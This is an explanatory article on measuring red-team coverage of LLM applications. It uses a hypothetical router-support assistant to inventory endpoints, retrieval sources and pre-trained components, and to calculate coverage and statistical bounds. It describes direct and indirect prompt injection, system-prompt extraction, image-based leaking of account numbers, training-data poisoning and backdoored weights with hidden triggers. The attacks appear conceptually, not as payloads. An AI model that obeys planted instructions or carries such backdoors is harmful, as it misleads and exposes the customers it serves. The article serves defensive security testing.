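# Attack-surface coverage in red-teaming of LLM systems: model endpoints, retrieval pipelines and pre-trained components

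## The parts of an LLM application and what red-teaming tests

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Since then, the usual targets of red-teaming in AI have been large language models (LLMs), which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of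 text to continue whatever text they receive, and the chatbots and other applications that companies build on them.

A red team often reports its result as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieved their aim. Suppose a team poses as dishonest customers and sends 5,000 hostile messages to a company's support chatbot through the chat window, and 15 of them get the bot to do something it shouldn't. The rate is only 0.3%, but it covers just the attacks made through the chat window. Before answering, the bot also reads from a large store of documents, some of them written by strangers, and it runs on models the company downloaded from elsewhere. The team didn't attack the documents or the models, so the company has learned nothing about them from this test.

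### One question, from the chat window to the answer

A hypothetical company sells home routers and runs a support assistant. A customer opens the chat window on the company's website, types that her router has kept losing its connection since last week's update, and asks how to reset it.

Her message arrives at an endpoint, an address or interface through which people or programs send requests to the system. The chat window is one endpoint, and the company's phone app uses another, a programming interface (API) that customers never see. Everything that arrives at an endpoint is outside content, because the sender chooses every word of it.

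The message first goes through a filter, a small classifier that sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The company bought the filter from a vendor, so the assistant depends on somebody else's component before it processes the question.

Next, the assistant retrieves passages relevant to the customer's question and gives them to the language model along with the question, because the model was not trained on this company's manuals. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The passages come from a collection of documents, or corpus, that includes manuals and help articles written by the company's staff, posts from the public customer forum, and old support tickets. An earlier process, ingestion, parsed each document, split it into chunks of a few paragraphs, and stored the chunks in an index. It stored each chunk with a list of numbers representing its meaning, computed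 by an embedding model that is free to download from a public repository. The same model computes numbers for the customer's question, and the retriever selects the five chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Anyone with a forum account and any customer who files a ticket can write text that ends up in this index.

The assistant then assembles the prompt. A template joins the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the five chunks and the customer's question into one long text. Many of the problems with LLM applications start at this step. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an LLM does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. It compares this with SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's input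 as a command. The template may label the forum post as reference material, but the model reads the post and the company's instructions as one stream of text and is not guaranteed to treat them differently.

A tokenizer then splits the prompt into short pieces of text, and the language model generates its answer piece by piece. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, come from another firm that publishes them for anyone to use. A contractor trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, on old support tickets so that the assistant would sound like the company's staff. A pre-trained component is any part that a company obtains ready-made from someone else. This assistant has five: the filter, the embedding model, the tokenizer, the language model's weights and the adapter.

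Last, the website turns the reply into a formatted page, with links and images, and the customer's browser displays it. A person who can influence the model's text can therefore also influence what the customer's browser loads.

### What an attacker could do, and from where

NIST defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can "try to enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" the system. The assistant's attack surface includes its chat window and the forum, even though nobody at the company would think of the forum as a way into the chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by what the attacker can control, and the four attacker capabilities they list fit the assistant well.

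An attacker with query access can send requests, as any customer can. This is enough for direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions meant to override the company's. For example, a customer might tell the assistant to ignore its refund policy and promise a refund, or to print its system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

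Resource control means that the attacker can change something the system will read later. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the attacker hides instructions in content such as a document and the system adds them to the prompt. Here he writes a forum post about connection problems and hides in it an instruction to send readers to a false login page. Days later the customer with the faulty router asks her question, the retriever selects his post, and the model may follow the hidden instruction. A test that consists entirely of hostile customers can't reproduce this attack, because the only person typing into the chat window is the victim.

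An attacker who controls training data can insert or alter examples from which a model learns. The contractor trained the adapter on support tickets, so someone who filed enough misleading tickets beforehand could have taught it a false reset procedure. This is poisoning, though usage of the word varies. The NIST glossary limits poisoning to interference with a model during training, yet the same taxonomy lists "knowledge base poisoning", the planting of documents in a RAG system, under indirect prompt injection. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) counts both planted documents and tampered training data as data poisoning. The wider usage, which covers inserting or altering data, documents or weights so that the system later misbehaves, is more convenient for listing everything an attacker could tamper with. But "we tested for poisoning" could then refer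 to the forum or to the adapter, and a reader needs to know which.

Model control is the ability to change a model's weights. An attacker with this ability can publish a doctored model and wait for companies to download it. The model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the contractor's adapter might answer normally until a question mentions one obscure product code, then recommend a harmful firmware file. Testers who don't know the code would find this only by luck, however many messages they sent. The company also can't count on removing a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further for its own purposes. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

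The team with the 5,000 messages used query access alone. It may have used it very well.

### Testing a model and testing a system

Red-teamers can test the model alone by sending it prompts directly and judging the replies. They can also attack the whole system as an outsider would meet it, with its filter, corpus, retriever, template and web page in place. Majumdar and colleagues call these the micro and macro levels, and criticize current practice for concentrating on the model. Their macro level covers seven stages of a system's life, from conception to retirement, and includes the question of whether the problem needed AI in the first place. That question is worth asking, but it isn't something an attacker could reach, so the narrower sense of "system" is enough for measuring how much of the assistant a team attacked.

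The results of the two tests can differ in either direction. The bare model may comply with a message that the filter would have blocked, so testing the model alone can make the assistant look more vulnerable than it is. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, therefore advises testers to send their attacks to the system's API, where the production filters apply, and to use the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions as in production.

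The opposite error, assuming that safe components make a safe system, is more dangerous. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that a system can be vulnerable because of how its components interact, even when each is safe alone. They add that a secure system can be built from insecure components, given proper controls. In the router company's assistant, for example, anyone may post on the forum, the model can include images in its replies, and the web page loads those images automatically. Each feature is ordinary, but together they allow a forum post to instruct the model to add an image whose web address contains whatever the customer has just typed, such as her account number. When her browser fetches the image, it sends the number to the attacker's server. Vassilev and colleagues mention image rendering as a feature that attackers may exploit in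 this way. Separate tests of the forum software, the model and the web page could all fail to reveal this vulnerability.

Sinha and colleagues chart 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, all drawn from an earlier review. In all of the AI papers, the red team exploited an AI component, but none reported a scanning stage, in which a security team finds out what there is to attack, or any exploitation of conventional software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none recorded an attack on an AI component. Each community seems to have tested the part of the system it understood, though published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private.

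Some people think this division of labour is right. They argue that AI differs in kind from other software, so AI flaws deserve their own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that treating AI red-teaming as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues oppose this view, arguing that attackers take the path of least resistance and do not care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. They seem right about attackers, but this doesn't quite settle who should do the testing, since two specialised teams could together test everything if someone checked for gaps in their coverage.

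Testing the bare model is also useful. Many applications may use the same model, so a developer who finds and fixes a weakness in it fixes it for all of them. The router company can reasonably rely on the results for what they cover, but they don't cover the company's forum, its template or the contractor's adapter, which the developer has never seen.

### Where the idea of coverage comes from

Programmers face the same difficulty. A program may pass its tests because it works or because the tests never ran the broken part. Programmers address this by measuring how much of the program the tests execute, a method first published in 1963. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, describes the simplest version, statement coverage, which is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests execute.

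The coverage figure depends on what is counted. Consider a small program that makes negative numbers positive and leaves all other numbers unchanged. A single test with −3 executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage counts the directions the program can take at each decision. This program makes one decision with two possible outcomes, and the test doesn't check what happens to a positive number, so branch coverage is 50%.

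Zhu and colleagues define a measure of this kind generally as a function that takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Testers must still check whether the program's outputs were correct, but the result doesn't affect the number for criteria that count parts of the program or of its specification. For example, a statement that ran counts as covered even if it gave a wrong result.

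The same holds for attacks on the assistant. If a team plants instructions in a forum post, runs the post through the real ingestion process and finds that the model ignores them, it has still tested that route. Coverage measures how many of the places open to attack the team tried, while attack success rate measures how often attacks worked in those it tried.

The borrowed idea fits LLM applications less neatly in two respects. First, a program statement has either been run or not, whereas an attack on a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A single try is therefore a poor test, and OWASP tells testers to run their attacks several times and report rates. Second, a tool can count a program's statements because they are all in its text, but someone has to write the list of places where an LLM application is open to attack. For the router company's assistant, that list has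 20 entries.

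## Listing what could be attacked

To calculate what share of a system a red team attacked, someone first has to list what the team could have attacked. This list is the inventory, and each entry is a unit. Nobody at the router company knew all of the assistant's parts, so several people had to piece the list together from drawings, logs and invoices.

Red-teaming guides now treat listing what could be attacked as a separate stage. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases and puts attack-surface mapping third, after planning and reconnaissance and before any attacks. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the mapping phase as it stood in the July draft. Testers chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, and mark its data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails. They then match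 published lists of threats to the chart to produce a test plan. For the final report, NeuralTrust mentions metrics such as attack success rate, recall and false-positive rate. Its examples don't include the share of the chart that testers attacked, though a team that has drawn the chart could add this with little extra work.

### From a drawing to a list

The company begins by drawing how data moves through the assistant, with a box for each program or data store and an arrow for each movement of text or files. The developers can do this by following a customer's question forward to the reply, then following a retrieved chunk back to the person who wrote it. When they trace a chunk from the staff wiki, which holds the manuals and help articles, they find that a customer wrote it. A nightly job copies popular forum posts into the wiki, which the developers had thought of as internal. The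 drawing also needs arrows for rare movements that they wouldn't notice by following a single question, such as the download of a new model or the contractor's delivery of the adapter.

Next, the company marks the trust boundaries, the places where data from people it doesn't control enters a part of the system that relies on that data. The chat window is one, and the nightly job that copies forum posts is another. A boundary can also lie inside the company's own data. Comments on all customers' support tickets sit in the same index, and only a permission filter, code that checks who is asking, stops one customer from seeing another's.

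The list includes every input channel, meaning every point where outside text crosses a boundary while the assistant is running. OWASP advises testers of RAG systems to list every document source, the indexing steps, the retriever, any reranker and the rules on who may retrieve what. For systems that can also take actions, OWASP's list of inputs includes tool outputs and messages from other AI programs.

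Each box then gets its own line, with the component's version, its supplier and everyone who can change it. The last item is easy to leave out. The contractor finished the adapter a year ago but may still have write access to the folder the assistant loads it from.

So far the list contains only what people remembered or thought to trace. The company checks it against its network logs, its cloud accounts and a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of models, datasets and libraries. The logs contain weekly requests to three chip suppliers' websites from a crawler that nobody had included in the diagram. One cloud account contains a model server that accepts requests directly, without the safety filter. The bill of materials has entries for the tokenizer, which the developers hadn't thought of as a separate part, and for a reranker, a second model that came with the search library.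 The retriever fetches 30 chunks, and the reranker scores them again and keeps five. The developers had believed that the retriever passed on only the five nearest chunks.

### What to count as one unit

The company now has a diagram of boxes and arrows and must decide which of them to count. This choice can greatly change the measured coverage, just as it can when choosing whether to count statements or branches in a program.

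The assistant has six endpoints, which are the easiest part of its attack surface to count. But a team could attack all six and claim full coverage without ever planting a document for retrieval or examining a pre-trained model.

Counting input channels adds the four document sources, for a total of ten. This count is better because it includes the source where the forum attack starts. It still leaves out the model weights, which the company downloads before the assistant runs, and the permission filter, which takes in no outside text but can fail by letting the wrong chunk through.

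A count of components includes the weights and the permission filter, but it misses attacks that chain several components, such as the forum post that used an image to steal a customer's account number. A team could check every component in that chain without finding the attack.

The company could instead count paths, each running from a source that an attacker controls to a harmful result. The image attack would then be a separate unit. OWASP recommends a test of this kind for systems that can take actions, in which testers check whether text planted in a document can trigger an action. However, four document sources, six endpoints and three harmful results (a false answer, leaked data and a request to an attacker's server) already give 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 combinations, and one more document source would add 18. Some combinations are impossible, since the model server answers without retrieving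 anything, but someone has to review them all to find out which. The count would also omit any paths the team hasn't thought of.

Finally, a unit can be a part of the system paired with a threat. A team then can't mark the chat window as tested if it has tried to steal the system prompt but never tried to obtain a false promise of a refund. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a checklist on an individual developer's website, has 480 entries of roughly this kind in 15 domains. It advises teams to mark entries that don't apply and record why, because a later change to the system may make them relevant. But the total depends heavily on how finely the author divides the threats. The atlas has separate entries for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, in web pages, in emails or tickets, and in logs, which another author might count as one threat. It also warns that the number of entries in a domain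 doesn't measure risk, since a system with one powerful tool may be more dangerous than a system with dozens of ways to attack its prompts.

The best of these units depends on the purpose. The company counts parts because people can agree on what they are, and it treats each document source as one part. It writes the threats and important paths beside the list, so testers can see them but the total doesn't change whenever someone thinks of a new attack.

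| Group | Unit | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Website chat | Type hostile messages, or get the page to display harmful links and images |
| | Phone-app API | Imitate the app and send messages in bulk |
| | Reseller API | Send requests with a key stolen from a shop that sells the routers |
| | Staff console | Log in as an employee and ask about internal documents |
| | Model server | Send requests that never pass through the safety filter |
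| | Old test API | Attack an earlier version of the assistant that nobody monitors |
| Retrieval | Wiki | Write a forum post that the nightly job copies |
| | Ticket comments | File a ticket and put instructions in a comment |
| | Uploaded PDFs | Hide text in a file attached to a ticket |
| | Crawled supplier pages | Alter a supplier's website before the crawler visits |
| | Indexing | Submit a malformed file that crashes the parser |
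| | Retriever | Word a document so that it ranks highly for common questions |
| | Permission filter | Obtain chunks from another customer's tickets |
| | Prompt assembly | Make a chunk look like the company's own instructions |
| Pre-trained components | Chat model | Publish weights that contain a backdoor |
| | Embedding model | Publish a version that places chosen documents near chosen questions |
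| | Reranker | Publish a version that favours chosen documents |
| | Adapter | Teach it false answers through misleading tickets |
| | Safety filter | Build in a phrase that makes it accept any message |
| | Tokenizer with chat template | Edit the template so that it adds an instruction to every prompt |

Two pairs of entries look similar but are distinct. The model server is an address someone can send requests to, while the chat model is a file someone can tamper with before the company downloads it. Prompt assembly is the company's own code for joining the instructions, chunks and question, while the chat template is a formatting file that comes with the tokenizer and marks where each speaker's text begins and ends.

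Another company might reasonably count the forum separately from the wiki and the chat template separately from the tokenizer, and get 22 units. That does little harm if the company sets its counting rules before testing starts. Otherwise, it can merge two untested units into one and make its coverage look better. OWASP tells testers to define their minimum coverage in advance and to report any untested source of documents as a finding.

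### Bills of materials for AI

Ideally, every supplier would provide a list of what is in its product, so the company wouldn't have to hunt for the components itself. Software companies already provide a similar list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which covers the libraries and other components in a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets.

The two main formats for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX began to cover machine learning models in 2023, according to Doerrfeld's *Leading SBOM Standard CycloneDX Now Incorporates Machine Learning* (2023). Its version 1.7 became an international standard with Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX version 3.0 has a section for AI. OWASP also maintains a free program that produces an AIBOM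 for models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the program's developers first presented it earlier that year and then moved it to OWASP.

There is less agreement on what an AIBOM should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements" in seven groups, parts of which are close to what a red team needs. One element covers the system's input and output endpoints, the movement of data between its components and the outside services it calls. Others cover each model's producer, its version, the earlier model from which it derives, and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The list mentions the tokenizer only as an example of how a model prepares its input, so a company that followed the list literally might never give the tokenizer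 an entry.

The working group states that its elements are not mandatory, and Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a minimum nobody has to meet can hardly serve as a baseline. They count 48 fields and consider some, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in the same way. They judged that in June 2026 there was still no broadly accepted view of what an AIBOM must contain, although both formats had made good progress on how to record the information. Ordinary software is further along, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated their list for it in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

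The bills are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran OWASP's program on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The program scores each bill out of 100 by how many fields contain anything. The mean score was 54.31, and no bill scored above 68.7. Every bill had all the required fields, but most of these, such as format and serial number, identify the document itself. Nearly all had a model description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text. About 39% named a dataset, and about 62% recorded the model's tokenizer.

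Some of these gaps may come from the program. Several fields, including the model's intended use, were empty in all 97,940 bills, which would be surprising if the publishers alone were responsible. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the program extracts information may affect the results. Dependence on publishers also limits other tools. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that AIBOM programs commonly take their information from the model card, the page on which a publisher describes its model. A bill produced this way will leave out the model the publisher started from if the card doesn't mention it.

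A bill of materials is a good way for the router company to find a forgotten reranker, but it gives little assurance that nothing else is missing. Even a perfect score would mean only that the known model was well documented. The adapter has no public model card, and the company could not learn from any model's description that forum posts end up in the wiki.

### Unregistered tools and hidden parts

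Some things an attacker could reach are missing from the diagram because the people who drew it didn't know about them. Employees adopt AI tools without telling anyone, which security companies call shadow AI. *AI Bill of Materials* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes an engineer who connects an outside MCP server (a program that gives a model access to tools and data) and thereby hands over the login details for the company's customer database. Conventional inventory software may record nothing unusual. According to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, firms such as Cisco, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks now sell products meant to track such tools.

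A company can also look for AI use in records it already has. Network logs show which computers contact the addresses of AI providers, expense claims show who pays for subscriptions, and the providers' billing pages show which access keys are in use. None of these records will show an employee pasting customer tickets into a chatbot on her own phone.

Bought services raise a different problem, because the company knows it has them but can't see what they contain. The safety filter's vendor may run its own model or forward every customer message to a third company that the router company has never heard of. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a law firm's article for manufacturers, treats this as a matter for contracts, which can give the buyer a right to information about components, data and model history. Until it has such a contract, the company can list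 the filter as a single unit and write "unknown" beside its contents. The G7 group similarly tells people who prepare bills of materials to write "unknown" when a supplier gives no version number. Testers can still send messages to the filter and see what it blocks, though they can't examine the model inside it.

These gaps matter because a coverage percentage doesn't show them. The developers' original drawing had only 15 of the 20 units. If a red team had tested all 15, the company could have reported 100% coverage even though the unmonitored test API and four other units were untested.

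### Estimating how much is missing

If two people search separately for the parts of a system that could be attacked, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many parts both missed. Ecologists do this with fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in the next catch. If most are marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the pond.

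Suppose the developers make their list from the drawing, and an engineer who hasn't seen it makes another from the logs, the cloud accounts and the bill of materials. The developers list 15 units and the engineer lists 14, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 15 + 14 − 10 = 19. The engineer found 10 of the developers' 15 units, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the units there are, then her 14 units are two thirds of the total, which is therefore 21. In general, if the lists have *a* and *b* units and share *m*, the estimated total is

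*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

The estimate of 21 suggests that about two units are still missing. The company searches again, and an old expense claim leads it to a second cloud account where the test API is still running, which brings the count to 20. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, so there may or may not be another unit. If the two lists had shared nine units instead of ten, the formula would have given about 23.

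The formula also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a unit any more or less likely to appear on the other, which is rarely quite true. Units that are hard to find by any method make the estimate too low. If the helpdesk vendor switched on an AI feature in a routine update and runs it on its own servers, for example, the feature would probably be missing from both lists. If each person can find only certain kinds of unit, the lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. The engineer, for instance, could not have found the prompt assembly in the network logs, because it is a few lines of code inside a larger program.

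Software can make some of the lists. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes separate families of SBOM tools that examine compiled programs, package information or source code. A company could run two of them and compare the results, but it would first need to check that both use the same names. Friedman and Leiserson note that naming software consistently is hard enough to have been the subject of several papers. If one list has "reranker" where the other has a product name, a single component is counted twice, which raises the estimate.

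Another way to check the inventory is for a manager to set up, say, five harmless AI tools around the company without telling the people who compile it. If they find only three, they have probably missed a good share of the real unregistered tools too. That share may be even larger than for the planted tools, because an employee who shouldn't be using a tool has more reason to hide it than the manager had.

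## Calculating the share that was tested

The router company's list has 20 units, and the team that sent 5,000 hostile messages through the chat window attacked one of them. Its coverage was 5%, and sending another 5,000 messages through it would not have raised that figure. The company hires the team again for a broader exercise. The testers attack five of the six endpoints, write forum posts for the nightly job to copy into the wiki, and do several smaller things that may or may not count as testing a unit. The company needs a rule for deciding what counts before it can calculate the coverage of the second exercise.

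### When a unit counts as tested

Ticket comments, a smaller part of the attack surface, show why a rule is needed for what counts as tested. A tester files a support ticket, hides an instruction in a comment and then asks the assistant about the same problem. The answers are all harmless. The model may have read the instruction and ignored it. But it may never have received the instruction, because the indexing program hadn't stored the comment yet or the retriever selected other chunks.

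A workable rule has four conditions. First, the attack must arrive by the production path, the route a real attacker's input would take. OWASP tells testers of RAG systems to put the attack in a document and send it through the real ingestion process rather than paste it into the prompt. A pasted attack skips the parser, which might have removed the hidden text. The production path includes the safety filter for the chat window but not for the model server, because an attacker who found the server's address would also bypass the filter.

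Second, the attack must test for a threat relevant to the unit. Every question to the assistant passes through the reranker, but a demand for a refund doesn't test whether somebody tampered with the reranker's weights.

Third, the testers must state how many attempts they made. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. None of the requests worked when sent once, but after 100 tries each, half had produced at least one reply that an AI judge counted as harmful, though some of the replies were incoherent. Results can also vary when the attacker is a language model. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by language models on a single conventional computer system. GPT-4o mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs and fully compromised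 the system in 56% of them, so a tester who ran it once could have concluded either that it was able to fully compromise the system or that it was not.

The last condition is proof that the attack arrived. For an endpoint, the company's log of incoming requests is enough. For a document, the testers can include a made-up word that appears nowhere else in the corpus and look for it in the log of chunks that the assistant put in its prompts. OWASP advises testers to confirm that the document comes up in retrieval before they judge what the model does with it. Model weights are a file and don't receive messages, so the equivalent proof is a matching hash, which shows that the testers examined the same file that the company runs.

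Units that fail one of these conditions aren't all in the same position, so the company records a level for each.

| Level | What the testers did | Units of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing | Uploaded PDFs, crawled supplier pages |
| Reached | Sent something to or through the unit, but tried no relevant threat | Old test API, indexing, retriever, permission filter, prompt assembly, all six pre-trained components |
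| Attacked | Tried a relevant threat, but didn't meet every other condition | Ticket comments |
| Attacked and verified | Met all four conditions | Website chat, phone-app API, reseller API, staff console, model server, wiki |

Only the six units in the bottom row count as tested. If the company counted every unit that the testers reached, it could report 18 of 20, or 90%. That figure is easy to produce from logs, but it is a poor measure of testing because ordinary use also reaches many units. A customer's question about a faulty router reaches ten of the 20: the website chat, the retriever, the permission filter, prompt assembly and the six pre-trained components.

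Some of the levels are debatable. The company leaves the safety filter at "reached" because the inventory lists its threat as a built-in phrase that makes it accept any message, and nobody looked for one. An assessor might instead mark the filter as tested, and count seven units, because the hostile messages also tried to get past it. The company can settle such cases consistently only because it wrote the threats down before the test.

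### From counts to percentages

Simple coverage is the number of tested units divided by the number of units in the inventory:

*coverage* = *tested units* / *all units*

| Group | Tested | Units | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Retrieval | 1 | 8 | 13% |
| Pre-trained components | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| All | 6 | 20 | 30% |

A report that covered only endpoints could truthfully give the share tested as 83%. The company should publish the figures for each group as well as the 30% total, because a team that had tested a few units in every group could get the same total.

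Simple coverage treats the old test API and the chat model as equally important. Risk-weighted coverage gives each unit *i* a weight *wᵢ*, and sets *tᵢ* to 1 if the team tested the unit and 0 if it didn't:

*weighted coverage* = Σ *wᵢtᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Suppose each retrieval unit and pre-trained component has a weight of 2 and each endpoint has a weight of 1. The tested units add up to 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7, and the whole inventory adds up to 6 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 6 × 2 = 34. The tested share is 7/34, or about 21%.

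These weights can be justified on the grounds that a planted document or a doctored model can affect every customer, while a hostile message usually affects only its own conversation. One could also argue for putting more weight on the endpoints, because anyone can open the chat window and very few people can doctor a model that the company will download. With double weight on the endpoints instead, the same test scores 11/26, or 42%. Both choices are defensible, so a weighted figure is hard to interpret without the weights and the unweighted figure. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of public benchmarks, rejects a weighting that would have put their coverage at about 80%, on the grounds that it confuses how much researchers have studied a threat with how much the threat matters.

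Both formulas give a unit full credit after a single threat. Unit-by-threat coverage is stricter:

*unit-by-threat coverage* = *pairs tried* / *pairs that apply*

The company considers five threats: a false answer, leaked data, a request to an attacker's server, an outage and a backdoor. Pairing each threat with each of the 20 units gives 100 pairs. The company removes 40 that can't occur. For example, the model server can't trigger a request to an attacker's server, because no browser displays its plain-text replies. The testers tried 14 of the remaining 60 pairs, or 23%.

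The total is a little below 30%, but coverage of the endpoints looks much lower than before. The testers tried 12 of the 22 applicable pairs for endpoints, or 55%. They tried four threats on the website chat and only two on each of the other four endpoints. On the staff console, for example, they tried to obtain false answers and internal documents but not to overload it.

This formula also has a weak point, because removing more pairs as inapplicable raises the share. If the company had removed 60 pairs, the same 14 would have given 35%. Readers need the reasons for the removals to tell whether the company was realistic or too generous to itself.

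### When the system changes

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. Two months later, the phone-app API accepts photographs, and the nightly job copies every forum post to the wiki instead of only the popular ones. The team tested both units before these changes, so the company can no longer rely on those two results. The tested share has fallen from 6 of 20 units (30%) to 4 of 20 (20%), but the original report still has 30% on its first page.

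Deciding which test results a change invalidates is harder. A new version of the chat model changes one line of the inventory, but all six tests depended on how the old model responded. On a strict view, replacing the model reduces coverage to zero until the team repeats the tests. An update to the safety filter raises a similar problem, and the vendor might make one without telling the company.

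A sensible compromise is to record which components each test depended on, and their versions or hashes. When a component changes, the company marks the dependent results as out of date and reruns a sample of the attacks to see whether the behaviour has changed. It should restore the coverage only if these reruns meet the same four conditions.

Results also become outdated when the system stays the same, because attackers invent new methods. OWASP tells testers to rerun their tests regularly, at least before deployment, and to reconsider their choice of attacks as the state of the art develops. Setting an expiry date for results is the simplest way to do this, though the choice of date is somewhat arbitrary.

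### What no successes in 100 attempts means

None of the formulas so far accounts for how hard the team tried. For the wiki, the testers wrote 20 forum posts with hidden instructions and asked five customer questions for each, for a total of 100 attempts. The marker appeared in the prompt every time, and the model never followed the instructions.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be about 3 in 100,000. If *p* were 1%, it would be 37%, so 100 failures can't rule that rate out.

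The usual convention is to put the upper limit at the rate for which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the exact 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given harm. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations, to remind them that a complication they had never seen could still happen.

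For the wiki, the bound is 3/100, or 3%. But an attacker can try more than once. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 3% and *K* = 100, it is about 95%. In the wiki attack, the attacker writes only one post, and every customer whose question retrieves it is another attempt.

The table shows how the bound and the attacker's chances fall as the testers make more attempts without success.

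| Failed attempts by the testers | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The 95% in the second row follows from the definition of the bound, which is the success rate at which 100 attempts would all fail 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to about a quarter, the testers need to make ten times as many attempts as the attacker.

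These are worst cases, not forecasts, and the true rate may be far below 3%, or even zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when people use them in further predictions. If we instead assume at the start that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then update on the 100 failed attacks, the attacker's chance is about 50%. Winkler and colleagues are also wary of such uninformed starting points, and prefer that people state what they already know about the risk. The company's test is compatible with both a safe wiki and a seriously vulnerable one.

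### What the bound assumes

It is doubtful that the 100 attempts in the company's own test were independent. They used only 20 posts, and whether an attack works may depend almost entirely on the attacker's wording. If so, the four extra questions for each post added very little, the test had effectively 20 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 14%. The posts were also split evenly between two threats, so the result for either threat alone rests on only ten posts and is weaker still.

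It is also doubtful that every attempt has the same chance of success. If 99 of 100 wordings never work and one works half the time, a team that tries each wording once has a 50% chance of seeing no success. The average success rate is 0.5%, well within the 3% bound, yet an attacker who finds the wording that works and tries it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound applies only to attackers who draw from the same mix of attacks as the testers did, not to those who learn from their failures.

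*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by letting the success rate differ from one harmful request to another. This variation matters a great deal over many attempts. If each of 100 requests works 1% of the time, then 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once for about 63 of them. If one request always works and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but repeated attempts will succeed only for that one. This is why an attack that is less successful than another on the first attempt can overtake it later, as one did against GPT-4.1 mini by the fifteenth attempt.

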